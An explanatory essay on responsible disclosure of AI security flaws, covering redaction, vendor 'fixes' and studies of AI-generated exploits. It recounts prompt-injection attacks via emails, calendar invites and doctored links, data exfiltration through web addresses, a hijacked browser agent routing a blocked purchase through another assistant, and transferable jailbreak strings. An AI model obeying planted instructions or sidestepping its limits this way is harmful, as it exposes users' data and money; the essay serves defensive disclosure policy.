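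Two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a forged proof for a better circuit that no quantum computer could run. The proof passed Google's unpatched checking code because the program that tested the circuits had bugs. Google fixed them, and its scientific claims still stand. Readers of such a proof therefore have to trust the code around it as well as the mathematics. Ivezic, a consultant on quantum security, reports in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that a French researcher published equivalent circuits about two months after Google's announcement. Craig Gidney, who designed the originals, commented that the announcement itself had helped by telling people that a solution existed. Any redacted talk also gives people that information.

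Zero-knowledge proofs are probably of little use for AI assistants at present. To prove that a hidden message works on the email assistant, the researcher would have to run the whole model inside the proof. She can't do this with a hosted model, because the vendor won't give her a copy. Even with an open-weight model, the calculation would be enormous, so a hash is the realistic option for most speakers.

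### When nobody can check the claim

Critics of redaction say that an audience has to take a redacted claim on trust, and a case from 2025 illustrates the problem. On 29 May, an independent researcher sent OpenAI an encrypted report that users could see parts of other people's chatbot conversations. The researcher avoided OpenAI's bug bounty because of its secrecy terms, and received only an automatic reply. On 15 July, 47 days later, the researcher posted a public notice, following the 45-day convention. The notice described how serious the flaw was and advised people not to share sensitive material with OpenAI's models, but included no technical details or steps to reproduce the flaw.

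OpenAI's security team answered the next day. It said that a very long audio recording could reach the model as an empty request, and the model would then make up a reply. The researcher had mistaken an invented financial report on a real company for another customer's document. OpenAI had already fixed the bug, and the researcher accepted the explanation and apologised.

After nearly seven weeks of silence, the notice got an answer within a day, which supports the argument for deadlines. But it also publicized a leak that had not happened. If the researcher had published the technical details, other people could have repeated the test and might have noticed that the company's supposed accounts were full of suspiciously round numbers. A hash would not have helped, because it would only have proved that the researcher had written the mistaken report by 15 July.

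Carlini, Cheng and colleagues concede this limit in a footnote, noting that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Critics of the Mythos announcement made the objection more forcefully. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, published by flyingpenguin, complained that Anthropic had claimed thousands of zero-day flaws, yet its 244-page description of the model had no count of them, no list of CVE identifiers and no false-positive rate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic had extrapolated its claim of thousands of severe flaws from 198 manual reviews, in which contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time.

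The evidence is much better now. By November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94%. Anthropic pays these firms, and the confirmed findings include some that other people had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The 733 CVE records and GitHub security advisories issued for Anthropic's findings are stronger evidence, because the company lets the software's maintainers decide whether to create an advisory. Outsiders can't yet check all of these records because only some are public. Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings that the outside firms hadn't checked, and says these may include false positives.

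In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings. Outsiders could not have spotted the duplicates from the ledger, because two reports of the same bug have different hashes.

Confirmation from the vendor answers the objection better, because the vendor can test the full attack. OpenAI's confirmation of gpt-3.5-turbo's width was convincing partly because a company has little reason to exaggerate how well someone has attacked it. A denial is weaker evidence, because a company does have reason to play down an attack. If a vendor ignores the report, as four did in the 2024 side-channel case, the speaker could ask an independent security firm or CERT/CC to repeat the attack privately and agree to be named on stage.

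The researcher with the email assistant could therefore show a hash on her last slide, say who had reproduced the attack, and report how many attempts were made and how many succeeded. She should also give a calendar date for publishing the full report. If she promises to publish it only after a fix, and the vendor never offers more than a mitigation, the audience may never get to check her claims.

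## What counts as a fix in an AI system

A researcher who promises to wait for a vendor's fix should first ask what the vendor would count as one. For most ordinary software, a fix means that an engineer rewrites the faulty code and ships a new version, which stops the attack and close variants of it. An AI vendor can announce a fix after doing much less, and its customers may be nearly as exposed as before.

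### Four things a vendor may have done

When the vendor of the email assistant tells the researcher that it has fixed the flaw, it may only have blocked the message she sent in. An engineer could do that in an afternoon, and an attacker can get past the block by rewording the message.

The vendor may instead have added a filter, often a classifier, a model trained to spot text that looks like a hidden instruction. A filter can stop wordings that nobody has reported yet. But its results are estimates, so it will miss some attacks, and a patient attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets through.

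Another option is to limit what the assistant may do. The vendor could stop it from sending files outside the company, or make it ask the worker before it sends anything. The stranger's message may still take control of the assistant, but the stranger gains less. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes one such limit, a "hard boundary" that keeps an AI agent away from the files on its user's computer. A soft boundary presumably depends on the model or a filter recognising the attack.

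Finally, the vendor may have removed the cause. For prompt injection this would mean a model that never treats a stranger's text as its user's instructions, and nobody seems to have built one that is as useful as current models. Other flaws in AI products have more familiar causes. In June 2026, Zenity told OpenAI that a doctored ChatGPT link could create an AI agent inside the victim's company that took orders from the attacker. According to the journalist Kevin Townsend, Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that Zenity saw the flaw as an evolution of cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link makes someone's logged-in browser do something she never asked for. Web developers have long known how to prevent that attack, so OpenAI could probably remove the cause in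 this case.

The researcher can often tell which repair the vendor made by testing it. If the attack works again after a light rewording, the vendor has blocked only her message. If most rewordings fail but one in fifty works, there is probably a filter. If the assistant obeys the message but can't send the file, the vendor has limited what the assistant may do. If every attack fails, it is harder to tell whether the vendor removed the cause or she hasn't tried hard enough.

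### Zenity's talk of August 2025

In their 2024 Black Hat talk, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Zenity's researchers showed how they had hijacked Microsoft's office assistant by planting instructions in emails, Teams messages or calendar invitations. They returned on 6 August 2025 with attacks on six products. Their newsletter *Pwn the Enterprise*, sent out before the video was ready, listed what each attack did and how the vendor had responded.

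| Product | What the attack achieved | Vendor's answer | Bounty | Status on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, connected to Google Drive | Sent secret keys from the victim's files to the attacker; planted false memories that affected later advice | Changed the product | $1,111 | Fixed: "injection we used no longer works" |
| Copilot Studio | Sent customer records to the attacker | Changed the product and rated the flaw critical | $8,000 | Fixed, with the same explanation |
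| Cursor with Jira, a tool for tracking work requests | Collected login details from a developer's computer | Called it a known issue and advised users to review what they connect | None listed | Ticket closed |
| Salesforce Einstein | Changed customers' email addresses so that their mail went through the attacker | Already knew and was working on it; gave no date | None listed | Ticket closed; more than 90 days had passed |
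| Google Gemini | Gave the user the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's; urged the user to click a malicious link | None quoted | None listed | Ticket closed; more than 90 days had passed |
| Microsoft Copilot | Sent the user a malicious link in reply to a request to summarise her email | None quoted | None listed | Same as Gemini; the 2024 attacks still worked |

Zenity's researchers qualified the word "fixed" for both products, but press coverage left out the qualification. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Hacker, bodyguard, target* that OpenAI had fixed the flaw, and The Jerusalem Post described it as "fully patched". A speaker who wants the qualification understood should probably put it on the slide that reporters will photograph.

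A fix can cover very little, as a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio shows. Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, and got the replica to email customer data to an outsider without any human involvement. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the firm reported the flaw on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix 62 days later, on 24 April. Zenity tested the fix the next day and recorded a "successful remediation". Yet *AgentFlayer* also says that Microsoft seems mainly to have used classifiers to catch Zenity's message, and that prompt injection was still possible. Both statements can be true, because Zenity's tests showed only that the messages it had already sent no longer worked.

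The article also tells customers how to list the exact addresses that may trigger the agent. A company could do that on the day of the talk, regardless of what Microsoft had done, and it would stop a stranger's email from reaching the agent.

The closed tickets are harder to interpret, because a vendor can close a ticket when it has fixed the flaw, refuses to fix it, or is already tracking it. According to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, Zenity said vendors had marked the four unpatched products as "won't fix". Ynet's *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* (2025) reported that these vendors had dismissed the flaws as intended behaviour. Both descriptions conflict with a reply Zenity published from Salesforce's security team, which said engineers were working on a fix.

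Salesforce then told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the specific issue on 11 July, 26 days before the talk. It may not have told Zenity, or the speakers may not have tried the attack again since. Speakers who name products should rerun every attack in the week of the talk and ask each vendor for a current statement. Google also said it had recently deployed layered defences that "fix this type of issue", but it didn't say whether Zenity's own attack on Gemini still worked.

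Zenity sells products that protect AI agents, so it benefits if customers conclude that vendors' own repairs don't hold. Its *AgentFlayer* (2025), a page promoting the research, ends by offering a product demonstration. Zenity also overstated some of its results. The newsletter says the Copilot Studio attack took a company's entire customer database, but the demonstration took dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email, from a replica that Zenity had set up. Still, the attacks seem to be real. Microsoft and OpenAI paid for two of them, and Salesforce confirmed a third. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), whose author admits to being instinctively suspicious of researchers' reports, called Zenity's account of the Copilot Studio attack "sobering reading".

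### The exploit and the vulnerability

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had drawn the distinction behind Zenity's wording two years earlier, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They found that a simple but odd request could make ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and start reproducing text memorised from its training data, including strangers' contact details. They compared its output with nine terabytes of public web text and recovered more than ten thousand memorised passages for about $200. ChatGPT produced such text about 150 times as often under this attack as in normal use.

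*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post for general readers, appeared on 28 November 2023, exactly 90 days after the researchers reported their attack to OpenAI. It argues that a patch for the attack would not be a fix. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack that uses it. The post gives the example of a website whose database obeys commands typed into a form. The owner could block every entry that contains one dangerous command, but an attacker could use another because the database would still obey commands.

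The odd request to ChatGPT was the exploit. The underlying vulnerability was that the model had memorised a great deal of its training data and that people could push it out of its trained behaviour. OpenAI could easily filter out such requests, or train the model to refuse them, without changing what it had memorised. The attack had stopped working by the time of publication, according to SecurityWeek. Nasr, Rando and colleagues later extracted the same kind of data with two attacks that undo a model's training to behave, described in the 2025 version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*.

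The 90 days therefore gave OpenAI time to block one way of extracting the memorised text. The researchers judged it safe to publish, which seems right for that method, since a reader who copied the request would have gained nothing. Waiting for OpenAI to remove the memorised text could have meant waiting until it replaced the model. The researchers also had reason to doubt that the exploit would stay private, because in early August 2023, before they reported it, several other people had noticed the same odd behaviour without realising that the text was training data.

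### Whether anyone can fully fix prompt injection

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, in October 2025. Within two days, security experts were warning that attackers could turn it against its users, Nolan (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*. That December, OpenAI was treating prompt injection as a long-term challenge, according to AI News' *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. The company said it used automated attackers to look for new injections, trained the model against them and added safeguards around it, but it did not claim to have a complete answer.

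Other vendors also describe their fixes cautiously. Salesforce claimed to have fixed only the "specific issue" that Zenity reported. Microsoft says that, in multiple cases, behaviours previously reported in Copilot "could no longer be reproduced", and that its protections keep evolving. Microsoft also found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies trying to make AI assistants favour their products, so a filter has to handle prompts from ordinary marketers as well as criminals. Google made the most confident claim, that it had fixed "this type of issue", which is also the hardest for an outsider to check.

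Research on attacks also suggests that some AI vulnerabilities cannot simply be patched. At Black Hat in August 2026, Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers or browser assistants: Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* quotes Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, as saying "This is not a bug we can patch away". Bargury has a commercial interest in this view, as Zenity had announced $125 million in new investment that week, but researchers at the University of Washington also found no clear way to solve the problems they identified in AI browsers while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Firefox AI Mode, the least risky browser they tested, was also the least capable. A conference programme that Stanford (2026) posted for June lists a talk by Milad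 Nasr, by then at Anthropic, whose title says that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. An adaptive attacker studies a defence, then designs an attack to beat it.

Limits on what an agent may do are harder to bypass with clever prompts than a filter is, but they have failed too. On 22 October 2025, Zenity reported a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser that let a malicious calendar invitation reach files on the victim's computer. Perplexity released a patch in January 2026, but Zenity's researchers bypassed it by writing the file path differently, according to TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*. Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February that Perplexity's second fix worked. Zenity's later summary mentions two bypasses, so the second may have come after that confirmation.

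In other cases, the agent got around a restriction by using another product. Atlas had a rule against pressing the final button on a purchase, but Zenity's researchers hijacked it and got it to ask Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order. Atlas followed the rule as written, and the victim would still have paid for the attacker's goods.

A researcher who reports a prompt injection can reasonably expect the vendor to block the prompt she reported, improve its filters and perhaps restrict the product, but not to remove the cause. If she has promised to stay silent until there is a fix, and by that she means the end of prompt injection, she will have to wait for years and perhaps forever.

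### Hosted models

Waiting seems most reasonable for a hosted model, but even there a fix may not have reached every user. In April 2025, the security firm Tenable reported that a link could make ChatGPT submit a question its user had never typed. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* records that OpenAI had a fix in place for 1% of users seven days after the report and for everyone by the fifteenth day. A researcher who tested on day seven from an account that had the fix might have announced it when 99% of users didn't have it.

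The same product may also behave differently across apps. An attacker who controls an assistant can leak data by making it load a web address containing the data, since websites commonly log requested addresses. OpenAI added a first safeguard against this in December 2023. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that the safeguard was missing from the macOS and iOS apps, and that Rehberger found ways past it and presented some at Black Hat Europe in 2024. OpenAI was still explaining its defences against this kind of leak in January 2026, in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*.

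For a hosted model, the speaker should ask the vendor what it changed, whether every user has the change and which apps it covers. She should test the attack again shortly before the talk, including with new wordings. If the original message fails but reworded versions work, she can describe the flaw as open and explain how users can limit the damage. She should be cautious about showing the original message, even though it no longer works, because others could reword it into one that does.

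### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can fix the next version, and companies that run the current one can put a filter in front of it, but an attacker can keep using the old copy. This matters more for jailbreaks, where the attacker chooses which model to run, than for prompt injection, where the victim does.

Nasr and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023, because they also extracted memorised text from open models. They generated a billion tokens with each of nine models, and roughly 0.2% to 1.4% of the output was memorised from training data. They sent early drafts of their paper to the models' creators, but even retraining the models might not have solved the problem. Two of the models also had versions trained on data with the duplicates removed, and both of these versions repeated slightly more memorised text than the originals.

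An attack developed on an open model can also work on hosted ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that searched for a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, would make the model begin its reply by agreeing. The search needs access to the model's inner workings, which anyone has with an open-weight model. The researchers ran it on small open models, mainly versions of Vicuna, until they found strings that each worked on several requests and several models.

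They then tried the strings on commercial chatbots whose inner workings they couldn't see. The strings succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers suspected the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" reports that the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but it doesn't claim that any of the four had fixed the problem. The researchers also released their code. A vendor could block the attack strings printed in the paper on publication day, but anyone with the code and a copy of Vicuna could make new ones. A longer wait would have given the companies more time to prepare but would not have changed the copies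 of Vicuna that people already had.

Zou and colleagues also doubted that repairs after the fact would hold. Researchers had been fooling image-recognition systems with tiny changes to pictures for about a decade, and the best defences were so slow, and reduced accuracy so much, that hardly anyone used them. They thought language models might have the same problem. If so, speakers would have no lasting fix to wait for on hosted models either.

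A speaker who has found a flaw in an open-weight model shouldn't promise to wait for a fix. She can instead promise to notify the developer before the talk, which gives it time to change the next release and tell the companies that host the model. She also has more reason to withhold a working attack permanently, since it may stay useful for as long as people keep copies of the model.

### Flaws that several vendors share

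Vendors whose products share a flaw may fix it in different ways and at different speeds. Rehberger reported the web-address leak to both OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft dealt with it in May 2023 by generally preventing its chatbot from loading images, seven months before OpenAI added its first safeguard. If he had promised only Microsoft that he would wait for a fix, he could have explained the attack on stage that summer without breaking his promise, while ChatGPT's users were still exposed.

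Vendors may also disagree about whose flaw it is. One of Zenity's attacks on Comet, Perplexity's browser, let an attacker take over the victim's account with 1Password, a password manager. Zenity told both companies, and Channel Insider's *Zenity Labs Discloses Critical Exploits in Agentic Browsers* reports that 1Password placed the root cause in Comet. That seems fair, but 1Password's customers stood to lose their passwords. If Zenity had told only Perplexity, 1Password could not have warned them.

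Carlini and colleagues sent advance copies of their 2024 paper on the hidden size of commercial models to every company that might be affected, including those whose products they hadn't been able to test. This is a good rule for speakers, though each additional company increases the risk that the finding leaks.

Notifying every affected vendor doesn't guarantee that any of them will act. When the University of Washington group reported its findings to the makers of the browsers it studied, Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, Perplexity and OpenAI declined the report, and Google, Microsoft and Brave had good exchanges with the researchers. Zenity disclosed its 2026 findings to five vendors. Some issued fixes, while others argued that their products were working as intended.

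### Where the positions part

For many AI flaws, waiting for a fix and setting a deadline lead to the same result. OpenAI repaired the doctored-link flaw in four days and Microsoft blocked the Copilot Studio attack in 62, so either policy would have allowed a talk within 90 days, provided that people who would wait for a fix accept a filter as one.

Different disclosure rules would have led to different dates for a talk on the vulnerability in Perplexity's Comet browser. A 90-day deadline would have expired on 20 January 2026, before Zenity had confirmed a working fix. A speaker who waited for that confirmation would have waited until 13 February. A speaker who relied on Perplexity's assurance about the January patch might have given the talk while the attack still worked with a slightly different path. A speaker who insisted that Perplexity remove the cause might still be waiting.

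The sharpest disagreement is over flaws that the vendor doesn't intend to repair. Zenity reported its attack on Claude in Chrome to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and its attack on Atlas to OpenAI in January. It published the details in August 2026, after waiting at least six months. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that neither flaw had a patch by then. Anthropic had classed the findings as "informative", a label that usually means a report needs no immediate action. OpenAI had acknowledged the report but had no easy patch, because an AI browser is supposed to read web pages and act on them.

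Those who favour waiting can argue that Zenity put users at risk for nothing, since no repair was coming. Others can reply that a warning lets users switch off the feature, or log out of their other accounts before using it. The reply seems stronger when users can act on the warning and the speaker leaves out the working attack message. It seems weaker for a jailbreak of an open-weight model, where the public can do almost nothing with the warning. Carlini and his various co-authors also seem to have adjusted their disclosure to the flaw. They notified the companies about the attack that carried over from open models, gave OpenAI 90 days for the extraction of ChatGPT's training data, and waited until mitigations were in place for the 2024 model-size paper.

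The two sides also disagree about who decides that a repair is good enough. If the researcher promises to wait "until the flaw is fixed", the vendor can claim a filter for her one message satisfies the promise, or keep her waiting by saying that work is continuing. A promise that both can check would be better. For the email assistant, she might agree to speak once her original message and twenty rewordings no longer work in any version of the product, or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

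## Whether leaving details out slows attackers

If the email assistant is still vulnerable on the agreed date, the researcher can give her talk without the text of the hidden message. Leaving it out protects the office workers only if attackers then need longer to build the attack, and AI tools may let them work out the missing text quickly.

How much leaving details out helps depends on how long an attacker needs with the full details, how long he needs without them, and how long users stay exposed. If users stay exposed for *E* days and an attacker needs *t* days, they are in danger for *E* − *t* days, or not at all if *t* is longer than *E*. Suppose an attacker needs one day with the full details and six without. If the customers of an ordinary program take three days to install the fix, leaving details out prevents the attack. If they take ten days, it shortens the dangerous period from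 nine days to four, and if they take 60, it shortens it only from 59 to 54.

A talk makes attacks more likely only if it shortens the time attackers need to exploit the flaw. An attacker who already knows about the flaw, or can work it out from the vendor's patch, gains little from the talk.

### Anand's argument against the 90-day window

In May 2026, Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, argued in a blog post that the 90-day disclosure window no longer protects users. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists four assumptions that he thinks have failed: that the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw, that any other finder will be slow, that the vendor has a comfortable head start on the patch, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

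His first case was a flaw that let anyone get goods from an online shop for free. When he reported it in April, the company told him he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He asked how many others had found it without reporting it. The Tom's Hardware article *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* also quotes an engineer who sorts incoming reports and sees "a wave of duplicate reports within days" of each new discovery.

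In the second case, the makers of React, a widely used framework for building websites, had released several security patches. Anand gave the code changes to a language model and had a working exploit in 30 minutes. By his own account, the exploit could only knock an application offline, and he ran it against a test copy on his own machine.

The third case involved two Linux flaws. In late April, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, which it had found with an hour of AI scanning. A 732-byte script could use it to take full control of nearly any version of Linux since 2017, and Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days. A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag. He had agreed a five-day embargo with the groups that distribute Linux, but others had independently found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours. None of the distributors had a patch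 ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

These are one person's examples, and he chose them to make a point. He doesn't report how many patches he tried without success, or how long he would have needed without the model. Eleven reports of one flaw are also weak evidence of how often this happens. The 15-fold rise in duplicate reports to Google's bounty programme is better evidence that people now find the same flaws, because it covers a whole programme.

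Anand's cases are also weaker evidence about redaction than they first seem. The shop's customers couldn't have repaired its website, so publishing the details would not have helped them, and Anand didn't name the shop. He showed that the company was slow, which supports a shorter deadline. With React, the patch was already public, so a speaker had little left to withhold. In the Linux cases, the reported attacks came after somebody had published the details, which if anything favours leaving them out. Tom's Hardware mentions a general assumption that attackers had both Linux exploits before publication. If so, withholding the details would not have protected anyone, but nobody seems to have confirmed it.

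Anand wants vendors to start fixing critical flaws as soon as they receive a report, researchers to push for shorter deadlines, and administrators to install patches at once, none of which requires a speaker to show a working attack.

### Replies, and the use of a waiting period

Project Zero has accepted part of Anand's argument, since it is cutting its own deadline to 30 days by 2028, but it still gives vendors a fixed period. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes 90 days as a common deadline. Some researchers cannot follow Anand's advice because Chinese regulations have barred them since September 2021 from publishing details before a fix is available, or from sharing them with any overseas organisation except the vendor.

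Melissa Hathaway, a specialist in cybersecurity policy, starts from the same facts as Anand but calls for more coordination. In an abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), she argues that disclosure can no longer be "reactive or fragmented" and that governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations should manage it together. This is more a proposal than a rebuttal of Anand's argument. A large group would also probably find it harder to keep a secret than one researcher and one vendor would.

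Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on the blog, doubts that AI tools will keep finding so many flaws. He thinks they are mostly finding variations on well-known mistakes that companies had neglected for decades, so the workload should fall sharply after an initial clean-up. If he is right, duplicate reports should become rarer too. He offers no figures, though, and new code, some of it written by AI, will keep adding flaws.

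The best defence of the norm is that it has always had purposes besides secrecy. The Ben-Gurion team used the weeks before publication to help vendors test their defences, and Google used the months before the Gemini talk to rerun the attacks. This work was useful even if somebody else already knew about the flaws. A researcher who publishes on the first day leaves no time for it, and a vendor that expects to learn about flaws from conference talks has less reason to respond to researchers' reports.

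### What AI models can rebuild from a fix

Researchers have tested Anand's fourth assumption much more carefully than he did. Their tests measure whether a model can reproduce a flaw, which means triggering it, usually by crashing the program, and whether it can exploit the flaw, which means gaining something an attacker would want, such as control of the computer.

In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) gave a group of cooperating AI agents the public records of 841 flaws in open-source software. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the fix for each of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that people had already shown to be exploitable.

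Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's models on recent patches for Firefox and Windows. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some users haven't patched. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the compiled programs from before and after a fix, with no source code or description. The table gives the best model's result in each test.

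| Test | Sample | Reproduced | Exploited | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | 841 flaws published from June 2024 to May 2025 | 428 (51%) | Not counted separately | $2.77 per flaw |
| Pu and colleagues | 100 Linux kernel flaws | 56 | Not tested | 19 minutes and $4 per attempt |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | 18 patches | 14 | 8 | First exploit in under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours |
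| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | 21 patches | 18 | 8 | About $2,000 per exploit |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | 100 flaws from 53 projects | 88 | 20 | Up to 1,000 model calls per task |

Reproducing flaws was slow before these tools. Ullah and colleagues cite a project in which 43 people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or nearly ten hours per flaw. Their own system typically took about 18 minutes when it succeeded. The models don't seem to have been reciting exploits from their training data, at least in the Linux test. Pu and colleagues' better model reproduced 59% of the flaws patched before its training data ended and 52% of those patched later, a difference that was not statistically significant.

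Success rates depend heavily on the sample of flaws. *FORGE* (2026) collects earlier results that range from 87% of 15 flaws to 13% of 40. Pu and colleagues' better model succeeded on 29% of the flaws that depend on two operations colliding at the right moment and 64% of the others. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), agents handled flaws in simple libraries well but consistently failed when the target needed several connected services and a login.

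Turning a flaw into an exploit is harder still. Wijayadi and colleagues' best agent exploited 20 programs, but only two of them once they were compiled with standard protections. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the two best combinations of model and software solved 157 and 120 tasks within two hours with standard defences off, and turning the defences on cut their success substantially. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the total as 869 tasks, so the best combination solved only 18%.

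An ordinary attacker would have faced more obstacles than these researchers did. Xiao and colleagues switched off their models' safeguards, and so did Wijayadi and colleagues for their main tests. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports that refusals often reduce the number of exploits models attempt. Xiao and colleagues also attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs websites' code, separately from the rest of the browser.

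Model refusals protect people less now that attackers can download capable models and remove their safeguards. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an October 2026 report found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. This makes it hard to dismiss Anthropic's result as advertising for its own model.

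For ordinary software with a public fix, these results suggest that a speaker gains little by withholding details. Mozilla's fixes were public for a median of 19 days before the release that included them, and the Anthropic model took half a day to produce all eight exploits. Even if a speaker's silence had delayed an attacker by half a day, Firefox users would still have been exposed for more than 18 days. Windows users are in a similar position, since an update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the devices that Microsoft's automatic service manages. This evidence favours speaking early, at least to tell people to update.

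Shortening the time users are exposed would help more than leaving out details. Mozilla now releases its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. One proposal for open-source projects, mentioned in a comment on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), is to develop fixes in private, so that attackers can't study them before users have them.

A speaker also can't rely on the vendor's view that a flaw is hard to exploit. Microsoft rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the Anthropic model reproduced 13 of those 14.

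### What happens when a detail is missing

Three of the research groups also repeated the test with information removed. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the effect of redaction, although the researchers were studying AI agents, not conference talks.

| Test | Detail removed | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, 100 flaws | The developer's note explaining the fix | 56 | 39 |
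| Ullah and colleagues, 15 flaws | The security advisory and any proof of concept in it | 15 | 11 |
| The same 15 flaws | The fix | 15 | 10 |
| The same 15 flaws | Everything except a short description | 15 | 9 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, 20 flaws | The compiled fix | 5 exploits | 2 exploits |

Missing details matter. The fall of 17 in the first test is well beyond the ordinary variation between runs, since a repeat with the notes included gave 52. This favours redaction and fits the finding in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* that agents do poorly with incomplete information. *CVE-Bench* (2025) also reports that most agents did better with a description of the flaw, although one did better without.

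But the effect is moderate. Removing the developer's note reduced the better model's successes by about a third. The agents still reproduced nine of 15 flaws when they had only a short description, though these were easy cases that Ullah and colleagues had chosen because their system reliably solved them. Leaving details out also costs attackers little money. For a flaw in sqlparse, a tool for reading database commands, the agents spent 9 minutes and $0.67 without the advisory, and 20 minutes and $4.50 with only the description.

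Pu and colleagues sorted the developers' notes by how much they revealed. Eight gave steps for triggering the flaw, and removing them cut the better model's successes from six to four. Another 79 only acknowledged that someone could trigger it, and removing those cut the success rate from 56% to 37%. The remaining 13 didn't acknowledge a flaw, and removing them made no difference. So confirmation that a flaw exists, with a little context, helped the model nearly as much as instructions did, though eight cases are too few to be sure. Even a redacted talk always reveals that the flaw exists and some context about it.

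Ullah and colleagues' larger test covered 841 flaws, about half of which had no public proof of concept, but its results on whether having one helps are hard to reconcile. Among the 25 most common types of flaw, their agents reproduced 56% of those with a proof of concept and 43% of those without. They also report that 231 of the 428 reproduced flaws had none, which would mean that the agents did slightly better without one. Neither result is a safe basis for an argument about what to show on stage.

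Newer models may need the missing details less. Among Anthropic's publicly available models, Opus 4.5 reproduced 2 of the 18 Firefox flaws and Opus 4.8 reproduced 11. Ullah and colleagues used models from early 2025, and the same test today would probably show a smaller penalty for missing information.

### How soon attacks follow disclosure

Records of real exploits, which cover a longer period than the laboratory tests, show that the time between disclosure and exploitation has fallen steeply. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset that pairs 3,549 flaws with the first trusted exploit for each. The median gap was 771 days in 2018 and zero in 2025 and 2026.

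Taken literally, a median of zero means that for half of these flaws an exploit existed by the day of disclosure, so no speaker could have protected anyone by being vague afterwards. There are good reasons not to take it so literally:

- The dataset includes only flaws that somebody exploited, and leaves out all the others.
- Its sources include ExploitDB and Metasploit, collections to which researchers contribute, so the first exploit may be a demonstration.
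- It counts in whole days, which turns a gap of a few hours into zero.
- A flaw disclosed in 2026 can't yet have a gap of 771 days, so slow cases may be missing from recent years.

*Certifying Ghosts* also points out that most of the fall came between 2018 and 2023, before AI agents could do this work, so Anand may be right about the speed but wrong about the main cause.

Older cases suggest that defenders were used to having weeks or months to patch. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, and that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear in 2023. They also cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Users often took even longer to patch. Wijayadi and colleagues cite a finding that 3% of the most popular secure websites were still vulnerable to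 the Heartbleed flaw almost two months after its disclosure.

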